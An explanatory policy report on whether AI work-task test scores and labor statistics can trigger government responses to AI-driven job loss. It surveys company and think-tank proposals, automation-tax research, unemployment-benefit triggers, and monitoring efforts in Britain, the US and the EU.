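Some critics who think large job losses are possible doubt that model tests can be used to predict them. Smith says AI might eventually destroy many jobs, but nobody can tell in advance whether a technology will replace workers or make them more valuable. James Watt could not have predicted most uses of steam power. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted that AI would soon make human radiologists unnecessary, but hiring and pay for radiologists boomed.

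Testing AI on reading scans might well have supported Hinton's prediction about radiologists. The test would have measured a task that AI does well, but not what radiologists would do with the time they saved or how many more scans hospitals would order. High test scores predict job losses poorly for the same reason.

Better-known measures of AI's effect on jobs have problems too. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, compared five measures of exposure to AI. Lichtenberg reports that they differed most for the jobs people most want to flag as at risk, such as telemarketers, tax preparers and writers. Measures based on what AI could do showed higher exposure than measures based on how people use it. A work test avoids some of this guesswork because graders see what the model produces.

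Publishing scores could also mislead people. Narayanan, who leads a team that evaluates AI agents, says in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that the public tends to take better benchmark results as a sign that agents will soon take everyone's jobs. His team tries to include other factors that matter for real-world use in its evaluations. Tawil likewise recommends tracking work tests alongside measures of reliability, early adoption, and whether AI is helping workers or replacing them.

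Smith's objection is the hardest to answer with a better test, because whether AI replaces a worker depends partly on what her employer and its customers decide. Testers could still check whether there is any substantial part of her job that the model can't do. In radiology, that would have meant testing a model on the rest of a radiologist's work as well as on reading scans.

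## Who could act on a result, and what would trigger action

A developer is usually the first to learn that its model can do a lot of paid work, but the developer can do little to help the people who lose that work. Legislatures can help them much more, though they may not act until unemployment has risen.

### Powers that exist and powers that need new law

| Actor | What it can do now | What a legislature would have to add |
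|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Delay a model, raise its price, design it to assist people, warn governments | Permission to slow down together, or a duty to do so |
| Employers | Retrain staff, keep hiring beginners, cut hours instead of jobs | A duty to do these things, or a reward for doing them |
| Benefit agencies | Pay existing benefits and improve their computer systems | Longer benefits, or benefits for people who have never had a job |
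| Central banks | Cut interest rates and support bank lending | Direct payments to displaced workers |

Delaying a model would save few jobs as long as rivals sell similar models, and raising its price might not save many either. If bookkeeping software costs $5,000 a year and replaces $40,000 of wages, its price would have to rise eightfold to match the cost of the bookkeeper. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to raise prices or limit sales, so developers might need a government's permission to slow down together.

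Product design may matter more, since young people's employment has fallen mainly in occupations where people hand whole tasks to AI. A developer could build software that drafts entries for a bookkeeper to approve, but a customer who doesn't want to employ a bookkeeper could buy a different product. Warning a government about a high score before release is easier, because it costs the developer almost nothing and gives customers no reason to leave.

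Employers decide what happens to the time that AI saves. Anthropic recommends that they plan how to use it rather than cutting jobs by default, and that they redesign entry-level jobs around AI. US law requires most employers with at least 100 workers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. Smaller firms are exempt, and no firm has to announce that it will stop hiring.

Benefit agencies can only pay what the law allows, but they can prepare to pay it quickly. Many US states run unemployment insurance on old computer systems that took months to deliver emergency extensions during the pandemic. A high score by an AI system on a test of work tasks could be a good reason to replace those systems before people need faster payments.

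The Federal Reserve can cut interest rates without new legislation, which helps when people are out of work because spending is too low. Lower rates can't do much for workers in an occupation that AI performs at an eighth of the cost, and they make it cheaper to build data centers. A central bank would be unlikely to cut rates because of a test score alone.

### Anthropic's three tiers

In June 2026, Anthropic published an Economic Policy Framework that ties its recommendations for the US government to the unemployment rate. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that if growth and unemployment both accelerate, high unemployment is the strongest sign that many people aren't sharing in the gains from AI.

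| Unemployment | Main measures |
|---|---|
| About 5% | Investment accounts for all Americans, wage insurance, training grants, easier entry to licensed occupations, tax credits for firms that move workers into new roles |
| About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits, help for workers in hard-hit industries, monthly payments to people who have used up their benefits or can't find a first job |
| Above historical peaks | Long-term income support and more public funding for work such as care and teaching. Candidates for further study include taxes on AI use, a basic income and public stakes in AI companies |

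Anthropic wants the measures at 5% to begin now, partly because investment accounts take a long time to grow. At a 5% annual return, $5,000 becomes about $5,800 after three years and $13,300 after twenty. An account opened when layoffs begin would therefore help very little.

Wage insurance works faster. If a bookkeeper who earned $50,000 can find only a $38,000 job, insurance that covers half the difference pays her $6,000 a year for a limited time, which makes the new job easier to accept. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* (2026) cites an estimate that one US program raised participants' chance of employment by 8% to 17% and largely paid for itself. Anthropic notes that studies in Canada and Germany were less encouraging.

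The monthly payments in the 10% tier would reach some people the current system misses. If employers keep their staff but stop hiring beginners, as firms in exposed occupations seem to have done, the graduates who can't find jobs usually haven't worked long enough to qualify for unemployment insurance.

Anthropic says it isn't ready to advocate specific new taxes or forms of redistribution for the highest tier. It also leaves the trigger unclear, because "historical peaks" could refer to the US unemployment rate of nearly 15% in April 2020 or about 25% in 1933. TechNews' *如果 AI 終使失業率高達 25% 怎麼辦* (2026) uses the higher figure in its headline and reports that Anthropic has pledged $350 million for related research and policy design.

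### Rules on the pace of displacement

If unemployment reached around 10%, Anthropic would also support government rules and incentives that manage how quickly firms displace workers. It argues that these must apply to all firms, because a firm that slows down alone "simply cedes the market to those that do not."

This argument is mostly right when rivals sell similar products, but less convincing for a developer with a clear lead. It also doesn't justify skipping steps that would lose a developer few customers, such as giving governments early notice. Anthropic has an interest in making the argument because it would lose revenue by slowing down alone, though that doesn't make it wrong.

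Anthropic doesn't explain what a rule on pace would require. A legislature could tax automation, limit layoffs or make firms phase in AI over several years, and each would need new law. The tax has small precedents. *Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2023) mentions that South Korea reduced tax credits for investment in automation and that Nevada taxed autonomous vehicles. A national rule would also have gaps. If it covered only domestic employers, a plumbing firm could send its bookkeeping to a supplier abroad.

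### Why slowing automation might help

Beraja and Zorzi argue that firms can automate too quickly even by the standards of a government that cares only about efficiency, not fairness. Displaced workers take a long time to find comparable jobs, and they can't borrow enough to live on in the meantime.

Suppose automation costs a bookkeeper $10,000 in pay this year but raises her pay by $13,000 five years from now, when she has moved to a better job. At an interest rate of 4%, the later gain is worth about $10,700 today, so she would come out ahead if she could borrow against it. But few banks will lend to an unemployed bookkeeper. If she needs the money badly enough to pay 15% interest, the later gain is worth only about $6,500 to her today. The firm's owners aren't short of money, so they discount future gains at about 4% and automate sooner than she would want.

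In Beraja and Zorzi's simulation of the US economy, the best response is a tax on automation that starts at about 5%, rises to 7% over a decade and falls to roughly zero by year 25. With the tax, automation takes 22 years to get halfway to its eventual level, instead of 15. Workers in automated occupations gain the equivalent of 0.8% more consumption, while other workers lose 0.19% and new generations lose 0.08%. The overall gain is small, but giving the average displaced worker the same help in cash would cost about $20,000.

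Lehr and Restrepo (2024), in *Optimal Gradualism*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming that firms automate inefficiently. In their model, a temporary tax is worthwhile because an extra dollar matters more to people who have just lost income. For a single disrupted occupation, the simplest version of their tax formula comes to

tax rate = N × g × D / C

where N is the number of workers still in the occupation and g is how much more an extra dollar is worth to them than to the average worker. D is how much 1% more automation widens the pay gap between them and other workers, and C is the cost of that extra automation.

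Suppose there are a million bookkeepers, a dollar is worth 20% more to them than to the average worker, and 1% more automation costs $200 million and widens the pay gap by $100. The tax is then 1,000,000 × 0.2 × $100 / $200 million, or 10%. If half the bookkeepers move to other occupations and nothing else changes, the tax falls to 5%. It eventually reaches zero because no bookkeepers are left to benefit from it.

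Lehr and Restrepo apply their full model to the automation of routine US jobs, such as clerical and factory work. They find that the best tax is 7.5–10% between 1985 and 1995, followed by a gradual phase-out. The tax lasts so long because they estimate that only 2.7% of the affected workers moved to undisrupted jobs each year.

But they find no gain from slowing the technology itself. A tax mainly discourages automation that was barely worthwhile, and it raises money the government can give to people. Slower progress makes even the most valuable automation more expensive than it would otherwise be, and raises no money. Their work therefore supports a temporary tax on the use of bookkeeping software, but not keeping a better model off the market.

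This conclusion may not carry over fully to AI. In Lehr and Restrepo's model, wages eventually rise for everyone, and there are no recessions or losses of political influence. Delaying an AI model could be worth more if it gave a government time to prevent a recession or a loss of political influence. They also assume that automating routine jobs saves about 30%, so their tax rates may not carry over either. If $5,000 of software can replace a worker with a $40,000 salary, a 10% tax on the software adds only $500, which won't persuade a firm to keep the worker.

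A tax is also a second-best solution. Lehr and Restrepo find that a government should instead directly pay everyone who lost income to automation, if it can identify them. Trade Adjustment Assistance, a US program for workers who lost jobs to imports, shows how hard this is, since its payments rose by less than one cent for every dollar that workers lost to trade.

*Steering Technological Progress* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2026) considers influencing which technologies people develop. For example, a government might fund software that makes bookkeepers more productive rather than software that replaces them. Such steering is more useful where the safety net is weak. It also becomes more useful as technology reduces the value of labor, but only up to a point, after which redistribution is the better policy.

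Anthropic cites all three papers, but they don't clearly support waiting until unemployment reaches 10%. In both tax models, the government acts early in the transition, while most of the affected workers still have something to gain from a slower pace. (Korinek and Restrepo both have links to Anthropic.)

Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist, has suggested a tax on tokens, the units of text that AI models process. As 赵 (2026) reports in *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来*, he compares it to a carbon or tobacco tax that discourages excessive use. Such a tax might be simple to collect, but it would fall equally on a firm that replaces its bookkeeper with AI and on a bookkeeper who uses AI to check her work. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo also consider lowering taxes on labor, which would make workers cheaper to employ without penalizing helpful uses of AI.

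### Proposals from OpenAI and from outside the industry

OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, released in April 2026, covers much of the same ground. It includes a public investment fund, higher taxes on capital, and cash and training programs that expand automatically when disruption passes "defined thresholds," which the list doesn't specify. OpenAI also wants workers to have a formal say in how employers use AI, and to share in productivity gains through better pay, better benefits or shorter hours. Harvey (2026) reports in *OpenAI Warns AI Could Hit Jobs, Taxes, and Society All at Once* that the full paper includes trials of a 32-hour week.

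None of OpenAI's 20 ideas directly limits how fast firms replace workers, so Anthropic goes further on this point. Neither company proposes a specific test score as a trigger for action, though both test their own models. OpenAI describes its ideas as early and exploratory, and Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) reports that critics see them as a cover for "regulatory nihilism."

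Research organizations that don't sell AI support some of the same measures, so those measures are harder to dismiss as public relations. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) sorts its proposals into "brakes, steers, buffers, and shifts," so it also takes slowing AI's effects seriously. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026) argues for helping workers now, despite uncertainty about the size of the disruption.

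People outside the industry disagree about whether to create programs specifically for AI job loss. AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* proposes a separate insurance scheme with income support and retraining. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* argues for repairing ordinary unemployment insurance instead, because nobody knows which jobs AI will affect. Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* warns that OpenAI's support for workers in particular industries could repeat the narrow eligibility rules of Trade Adjustment Assistance.

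The case for general insurance is stronger. A bookkeeper who loses her job needs to pay the rent whatever the cause, and she may not know whether it was AI, a recession or a poor manager.

Solon and Gramm, in *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition*, oppose such safety nets altogether, arguing that they have failed before and could leave millions of people idle. Marinescu (2025) addresses this kind of concern in *Resilient by Design*, arguing that generous support usually has a limited effect on whether people work. She adds that discouraging work matters less if AI makes jobs scarce throughout the economy.

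### Early warnings and late ones

If unemployment started at 4.2%, close to the recent US rate, and rose by 0.3 percentage points a month, it would pass 5% in about three months but take about 19 months to reach 10%. By then, nearly 10 million more people would be out of work in a labor force of 170 million.

Many of them would run out of money much sooner. Edwards (2026) notes that regular US unemployment benefits last about six months, less in some states, and that the country has no long-term unemployment program. A bookkeeper who lost her job in the first month would use up her benefits when unemployment was a little over 6%, about a year before the 10% trigger.

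A work test could give a warning before any of this happened, but the warning might be wrong. For example, a GDPval threshold of 50% would have triggered a warning, but total employment did not visibly fall in the following months. A government that had responded by sending money to displaced workers would have had difficulty identifying them.

In September 2026, Anthropic published three scenarios for the US economy in 2030, without saying how likely each one is. They show how the two kinds of trigger could give different results. According to Mediafax's *Scenarii-șoc prezentate de Anthropic*, AI can do about half of knowledge work in the middle scenario, yet unemployment among white-collar workers is only 4.5%. The National's *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (2026) adds that the labor share falls from about 60% to 56.1%.

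In this scenario, a capability trigger might well go off, but the 10% unemployment trigger would not. Whether the capability trigger would be a false alarm depends on whether people count a shift of nearly 4% of national income from workers to owners as a harm.

In the extreme scenario, overall unemployment reaches 11.9% and the labor share falls to 45.2%. Unemployment is then high enough for Anthropic's 10% tier but still below its 2020 peak, so the trigger, taken literally, would leave the highest tier's new taxes and redistribution unused, even though they are meant to address a falling labor share. Anthropic also advises governments to watch the labor share, wages, underemployment and labor force participation, but it sets no trigger values for them.

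### The record of automatic benefit extensions

Since 1970, the United States' Extended Benefits program has automatically lengthened unemployment insurance in states where unemployment is high. Anthropic writes that the program's triggers can go off late and unevenly, and that Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions as well. Anthropic suggests an automatic trigger that works the same way in every state.

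A trigger can fail by taking effect too late. One rule, which states may choose to adopt, extends benefits if a state's unemployment rate averages at least 6.5% over three months and is at least 10% higher than in the same months of either of the previous two years. If a state's unemployment rate started at 4.2% and rose 0.3 percentage points a month, the state would meet this rule after about nine months. By then, the bookkeeper who lost her job in the first month would have been without benefits for about two months.

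The comparison with earlier years could also end the extension while jobs were still scarce. If unemployment rose to 10% and stayed there, after two years it would no longer be higher than in the earlier years, and the extension could end. That may be acceptable in an ordinary recession, when unemployment usually starts to fall within a few years, but it would be a serious flaw if AI had permanently reduced the demand for labor.

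Extensions also don't help people who never qualified. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* explains that workers generally need to have 12 months of sufficient earnings and be looking for work. A better trigger would therefore need to come with broader eligibility.

### Combining triggers

A trigger could be based on how quickly unemployment rises instead of on it reaching a high level. Economists already use such a rule to spot recessions. In the example above, the three-month average unemployment rate would be more than half a point above its starting level after three months, 16 months before unemployment reached 10%. However, ordinary recessions would also set off this trigger.

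Unemployment benefits can help people whether or not AI caused their job losses. A rule that slows AI adoption would need evidence that AI was responsible, such as job losses concentrated in occupations where models had recently improved, because slowing AI would do little good in a recession caused by, say, an oil shock. Even that evidence could be hard to interpret, since a downturn that began for other reasons could lead firms to automate work they had already planned to automate. The AI Frontiers roadmap cites research suggesting that up to 90% of automation-related job losses happen in the first year of recessions.

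How much evidence a government needs also depends on what a response costs and how much it would save. If a response costs C, and acting early saves B when mass displacement follows, acting early is worthwhile on average when the chance of displacement is greater than C / B. For example, if modernizing benefit systems costs $1 billion and would save $20 billion, it is worthwhile when the chance of displacement is over 5%. If slowing AI adoption costs $50 billion in lost output and would save $100 billion, the chance would have to be over 50%.

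A high test score might justify some responses long before others. Governments could use test scores to decide when to prepare, falling vacancies in exposed occupations to decide when to help new graduates, and rising unemployment to decide when to extend unemployment benefits. Limiting the pace of displacement would require several of these signals together. Requiring more than one signal reduces false alarms but delays the response until the last required signal appears.

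Politics is another reason to agree on triggers in advance. Axios' *OpenAI proposes new AI doom scenario* (2026) judges that OpenAI's ideas would become politically viable only if AI disrupted the economy enough to scramble US political coalitions. A legislature that waits for that moment will be designing benefits while millions of people are already applying for them. An automatic trigger may be easier to pass while unemployment is low, because the program costs little until the trigger is met and few voters know whether they will need it.

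## How governments monitor and report AI's effect on jobs

A trigger only works if someone measures the value it depends on. Statistical offices publish unemployment rates every month, but governments have only recently begun to collect data on how much AI affects them. Britain has set up a research institute to study this, the United States relies mainly on surveys and layoff notices, and the European Union is planning an expert group.

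The table compares the main arrangements under which companies report to a government. None of them obliges the government to act if the results are bad.

| Arrangement | Who reports, and what | To whom, and how often | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK company data | More than 20 large companies, on how they use AI and adapt their work | AI Economics Institute, with no set schedule | No |
| UK agreement with AI developers | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, on how people use AI | AI Economics Institute, with no set schedule | No |
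| US Census business survey | A sample of businesses, on whether and how they use AI | Census Bureau, every two weeks | No |
| New York layoff notices | Employers planning mass layoffs, on whether automation is a reason | State labor department, before each layoff | Yes |
| Federal bill introduced in 2025 | Large companies and federal agencies, on jobs cut, added or left unfilled because of AI | Labor Department, every quarter | It would be |

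### Britain's AI Economics Institute

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* (2026) announced the institute on June 8 and described it as the first government-backed body of its kind in the world. The Treasury and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology run it jointly. Simon Johnson, a co-winner of the 2024 Nobel Prize in economics, chairs it.

The institute gathers and analyzes evidence on how AI affects productivity, jobs and growth in the UK, and builds models and scenarios of how AI could affect the whole economy. It also took over the AI and Future of Work Unit, a government team launched in January, along with its access to LinkedIn data on skills and hiring.

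In its prospectus, the AI Economics Institute (2026) says that current estimates of AI's economic effects rely largely on exposure. It wants to find out how deeply firms have built AI into their work, how wages and tasks are changing, and how AI affects the division of income between workers and owners of capital. It will also build dashboards for government departments to track AI adoption and its economic effects.

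Much of the new information is supposed to come from employers. More than 20 major companies, including BT, Accenture and the energy company EDF, have agreed to share data on how they use AI, support their staff and adapt the way they work. Computer Weekly's *UK government pumps £200m into AI skills and adoption* puts the number at 30 and also lists Rolls-Royce and the broadcaster Sky.

According to the law firm CMS's *AI and the workforce* (2026), the government is asking companies for aggregated information on changes in roles, skills, employment levels and job quality. Participation is voluntary, and the government has said it won't force companies to share data, though some fear that its demands will grow. BT had already made such figures public in 2023, when it announced plans to cut 55,000 jobs by 2030 and replace about 10,000 of them directly with AI.

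Companies that volunteer data are unlikely to be typical. A firm that has retrained its staff has more reason to share data than one that has quietly stopped hiring. A plumbing firm with thirty employees would probably never appear in the data, and it may adopt AI differently from a large company. The data could still help researchers understand how companies reorganize around AI, but they can't use it to measure how many jobs the country has lost.

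### What the AI developers have promised

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed a joint statement with the government when the institute opened. They committed to "close collaboration" and to sharing insights about how people use AI across the UK economy, including by building on data they already publish. The government promised to set up a working group with them by the end of June 2026.

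The statement doesn't specify what data each company will provide or when, and it includes no penalty for refusing. It also covers the use of AI rather than tests of what AI can do, so a developer could fully honor it without telling the institute how a new model scored on GDPval.

Usage data would be more valuable if researchers could connect it with government records. The institute plans to discuss what data the tax authority (HMRC) and the Office for National Statistics could make available for research. Johnson calls combining company data with tax records the "holy grail" of economic analysis, according to *UK AI Economics Institute Links Corporate Data with Tax Records*, a secondhand account from the news aggregator Head Topics in November 2026. The article also reports that developers hadn't turned down any of the institute's data requests, and that the usage figures developers publish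 generally leave out business accounts.

With the linked records, researchers could compare employment at firms that do and don't use AI, without asking any owner whether AI had caused a job loss. Suppose 1,000 small firms start using AI for their bookkeeping while 1,000 similar firms don't, and each group employs 30,000 people. If tax records show 29,100 employees in the first group and 30,300 in the second two years later, the difference is 1,200 jobs, or 4% of each group's original employment.

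They would still have to rule out other differences between the groups, since struggling firms may be quicker to try AI. Firms that use AI only through their accounting software or an outside bookkeeping service would also be hard to classify.

### What happens if the institute finds a problem

The institute's job is to improve the evidence that government departments use to make policy, but it cannot make policy itself. Neither its prospectus nor the launch announcement names a level of job loss, or a fall in vacancies, at which it must alert ministers.

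The AI and Future of Work Unit, which the institute absorbed, had a somewhat stronger brief, at least on paper. Markson (2026) reported in *New cross-government AI and Future of Work Unit launched* that the government wanted timely advice from the unit on when to introduce new policies. An expert panel that included the head of the Prospect trade union supported the unit's work. The institute will keep up the unit's contacts with unions and may well give similar advice in private.

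The public might not hear about a bad result promptly. The dashboards are for government, and the institute says it will publish "selected analysis" where this supports open debate. Some secrecy is reasonable, since companies will share more information if their competitors can't see it. But an unpublished warning puts less pressure on ministers, and a graduate choosing a career can't use it.

In November 2026, the member of parliament Catherine Fookes asked how the government was monitoring AI's effect on graduate and entry-level jobs. The minister Andrew Western pointed to the institute's funding, a new AI Taskforce, and training and job placements for young people (Fookes and Western 2026, *Labour Market*). He gave no figures on entry-level jobs and did not say when the government would publish any.

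The AI Economics Institute was still very new. Its July advertisement for a director, which closed in early August, listed the budget plan, governance and first research agenda among the things the director would have to settle. At the end of August, the UK government announced plans to open the institute to cooperation with other G7 countries, according to its *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*.

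The institute received another £23 million in the autumn 2026 Budget. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) had described £10 million a year for studying how AI will reshape jobs and industry, and at that rate £23 million would last a little over two years. *Budget Bytes* (2026), by the technology trade association techUK, lists £120 million for the AI Security Institute in the same Budget. The AI Security Institute, which tests models for dangers such as cyberattacks, is therefore getting about five times as much new money as the institute that studies their economic effects. But testing advanced models is expensive, and the AI Security Institute covers many more dangers.

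### Whether Britain uses model tests to watch jobs

The AI Economics Institute follows the organizational structure of the AI Security Institute, which evaluates AI models for the government, but its prospectus doesn't mention testing models. It plans to build scenarios with the AI Security Institute, the government's science office and the Bank of England to study how AI capabilities might develop and what that could mean for existing jobs. Future capability would be an assumption in these scenarios and would not necessarily be measured for each model.

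The UK's Future of Work Unit has been explicit about using AI test results. The UK government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market*, published in January 2026, cites GDPval's launch result and warns that its tasks are more precisely specified than real work. It proposes six groups of indicators to monitor. The first is AI capability, which includes benchmark scores and the length of tasks AI agents can complete, and draws on work by the AI Security Institute. The others are adoption, changes in jobs, differences between groups of workers, the wider economy (including the tax base), and new occupations.

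A dashboard with all six would show test scores beside vacancies and tax revenue, roughly the data needed to check whether the scores predict economic effects. But the UK government called the specific measures illustrative, and said the unit intended to publish updates if departments could agree on how. The June prospectus describes dashboards on adoption and economic impacts but does not list capability as a subject. The institute inherited the unit's work program, so its dashboards may still cover capability.

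The closest link between model testing and jobs is an experiment by the unit's research team at the AI Security Institute, reported in *AI and the future of work*. The researchers recruited 500 people online and gave about half of them, chosen at random, access to a leading language model from early 2025. The participants' tasks represented four broad activities from O*NET, the US database that GDPval also uses, and none required knowledge of a particular profession.

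| Activity | Effect of access to AI |
|---|---|
| Monitoring processes, materials or surroundings | Quality up 22% |
| Drafting and specifying technical equipment | Quality up 23% |
| Organizing, planning and prioritizing work | No significant effect |
| Interpreting information for others | Time down 42%, points per minute up 102% |

Across all four tasks, people with AI scored 25% higher and earned 61% more points per minute. Together, these figures imply that they took about 22% less time, but the difference in time was not statistically significant. If each person did only one task, each comparison had about 60 people on either side, so the results for individual tasks are very uncertain. AI systems did most of the grading, and their grades matched human graders' less closely on the planning task than on the others.

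Points per minute is also a debatable measure of productivity. A score of 10 after five minutes counts the same as a score of 20 after ten, but accounts that are half right are worth less than half as much to an employer who needs correct ones.

Like the biology trial with novices, this experiment measures uplift. The AI Security Institute also plans to give the same tasks to AI agents with minimal human input. A government body would then have its own evaluation of AI on occupational tasks, and could compare the agents' results with those of people who did the tasks with and without AI.

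Such a test would need more than the four activities to show much about particular jobs. The researchers chose activities that occur in all 412 of the UK's occupational groups, so the results apply widely but give little basis for distinguishing a bookkeeper's prospects from a surveyor's. The team is already adding more activities. It could also weight them by their share of each occupation's work and include tasks that require professional knowledge.

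### Surveys and layoff notices in the United States

The US Census Bureau's voluntary survey asks a rotating sample of businesses about AI every two weeks, making it one of the fastest measures of AI adoption anywhere. It is a good measure of how many firms say they use AI, but provides much less information about how intensively they use it or what would have happened to their staff without it.

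The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also called for an AI Workforce Research Hub in the Labor Department, which would regularly analyze AI's effect on jobs and prepare for different scenarios. The plan asked federal statistical agencies to study the subject with data they already collect. Neither measure requires employers to report more than before.

In November 2025, senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act. As introduced, the bill would require large companies and federal agencies to tell the Labor Department every quarter how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained, and how many positions they had left unfilled, because of AI. The department would publish the results. The bill wouldn't restrict layoffs or provide benefits to people who lost their jobs.

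Counting unfilled positions makes sense because the clearest changes so far are in hiring, but it is hard to do. An owner whose business grows without a second bookkeeper may never have created a position to leave unfilled, and he would have to guess whether he would have hired someone if AI didn't exist.

New York requires employers with at least 50 full-time workers to give notice of mass layoffs. In March 2025, the state's labor department began asking in these notices whether automation or other new technology was a reason for the layoffs. Employers who say yes then name the technology, such as AI or robots. None of the employers that filed notices in the first few months answered yes.

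That result could mean that AI had caused no mass layoffs in New York at the time. It could also mean that employers preferred not to admit that AI was a cause, or didn't know. Even if every employer answered honestly, the notices would miss the plumbing firm's bookkeeper, because the firm is too small to file one and one departure isn't a mass layoff.

In June 2026, Anthropic called for reporting requirements on AI developers, including itself, and on other firms. It suggested focusing on what can be observed directly, such as how intensively firms use AI and how productive their workers are at different levels of use, so that employers would not have to say what caused layoffs. Anthropic also wants a small government unit to track AI through each sector and flag early signals that should trigger a response. The British institute has a similar tracking role but no stated duty to flag such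 signals.

The Federal Reserve is also studying AI's effect on jobs. Chairman Kevin Warsh set up a task force on productivity and jobs as one of five policy reviews, according to Saphir and Schneider's November 2026 Reuters report, *Fed's Warsh to take stock of AI revolution*. The task force's public forum in San Francisco was due to cover possible large-scale job losses as well as faster growth and falling prices.

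Marc Andreessen of a16z, who denies that technology destroys jobs, leads the task force. Its members include Chad Jones, a Stanford economist who also works with Anthropic's internal think tank. They know the industry well but have a stake in how the public sees it. A review like this can change how central bankers interpret employment figures, but it doesn't produce a regular new measure or require companies to disclose anything.

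### The European Union's plans

The European Commission has promised to set up a high-level expert group on AI and the labor market. Goodger and Wierzbicka (2026), in *The EU Needs Dedicated Capacity to Track AI's Impact on Jobs*, report that the group will develop scenarios for AI's long-term effects and identify better tools for monitoring and early warning. Member states and companies don't have to report anything to the group yet.

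Goodger and Wierzbicka draw on a workshop in Brussels in June 2026, where economists, civil servants and civil society groups ranked what the EU should measure. Participants gave the highest priority to vacancies for junior staff, AI exposure and adoption by occupation, changes in firm structure due to AI, and the labor share. These measures differ greatly in how easily they can be linked to AI. Junior vacancies are simple to count, but they also fall in an ordinary downturn. When a firm removes a layer of management, its own executives may give different reasons for the change.

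Participants also warned against treating an occupation's exposure to AI as its risk of displacement, or firms' spending on AI as proof that they use it successfully. They wanted to compare such claims with records of actual use.

Only AI providers can collect comprehensive usage data, and Goodger and Wierzbicka argue that these companies benefit more from the belief that AI at work is inevitable than from transparency. They therefore want the law to require providers to give researchers access to the data. That would go further than the British joint statement, which lets developers choose what to share.

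Requiring AI developers to give researchers access to usage records has drawbacks. The records can contain trade secrets and private conversations, so researchers would need secure facilities and limits on what they could take out. Developers could also technically comply by providing files that outsiders can't interpret. A law could reduce this problem by specifying a few standard measures for each occupation and country, such as the number of tasks and the share that people delegate entirely to AI.

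Goodger and Wierzbicka propose an EU counterpart to the AI Economics Institute within the Commission's employment department. It would publish live dashboards instead of occasional reports and work with the EU's vocational training agency. It would also work with the AI Office, which supervises the developers of general-purpose models, and this could combine the department's evidence on jobs with evidence from developers. Trade unions want more transparency inside workplaces. They are asking the EU to extend its rules on disclosing how algorithms manage platform workers, such as delivery riders, to other sectors.

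### Why employers may give the wrong answer

Suppose a company cuts 100 office jobs after its sales fall and it buys new AI software. Its managers think they would have cut 70 jobs without the software. If a form asks how many layoffs were substantially due to AI, the company could defend an answer of 0, because falling sales were the main reason. It could also answer 30, the number of extra jobs cut, or 100, if the software made it possible to cut so many at once.

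Companies have reasons to understate or overstate AI's role in job cuts. A company that worries about unions, customers or future regulation may blame the economy, while one that wants to impress investors may credit AI for cuts it would have made anyway. Penalties for false reports wouldn't help much, because the true answer depends on whether the company would have made the same cuts without AI, which it never had to decide.

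A more promising approach is to ask companies for facts, such as how many people they employ in each occupation, how many entry-level workers they hired, and which tasks they have given to AI. Researchers can then estimate AI's effect on jobs by comparing companies, as they could with the UK's linked tax records. Small firms would find detailed forms a burden, so a government might survey a sample of them and require regular reports only from large employers.

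### Test scores and job statistics in different hands

AI developers hold the test scores and usage data, while statistical offices and tax authorities know who has a job and what it pays. Employment data alone can't show whether a pause in job losses comes from slow adoption or from work that AI can't do. Testers also need employment data, because scores alone can't show whether their last warning about job losses was right.

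Britain could probably connect the testing of AI models with the tracking of their effects on workers more easily than most countries, because it has a government body for each. The AI Security Institute's risk areas include "societal resilience", which covers risks that emerge when widely used AI interacts with economic structures, so its work on jobs fits its existing remit. The job advertisement for the AI Economics Institute's director says the work should complement the AI Security Institute's without duplicating it, which suggests that the AI Economics Institute could track workers while the AI Security Institute tests models.

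Suppose the AI Security Institute tests a new model in March and finds that its success rate on bookkeeping tasks has risen from 40% to 80%, while its rate on payroll tasks has stayed at 40%. It could pass the results to the AI Economics Institute, which would record a prediction that vacancies for bookkeepers will fall relative to those for payroll clerks. By the following March, job advertisements would give some evidence of whether it was right. Because one pair of occupations would prove little, it would take 50 or 100 such predictions to begin to show how much warning test scores give of falling vacancies.
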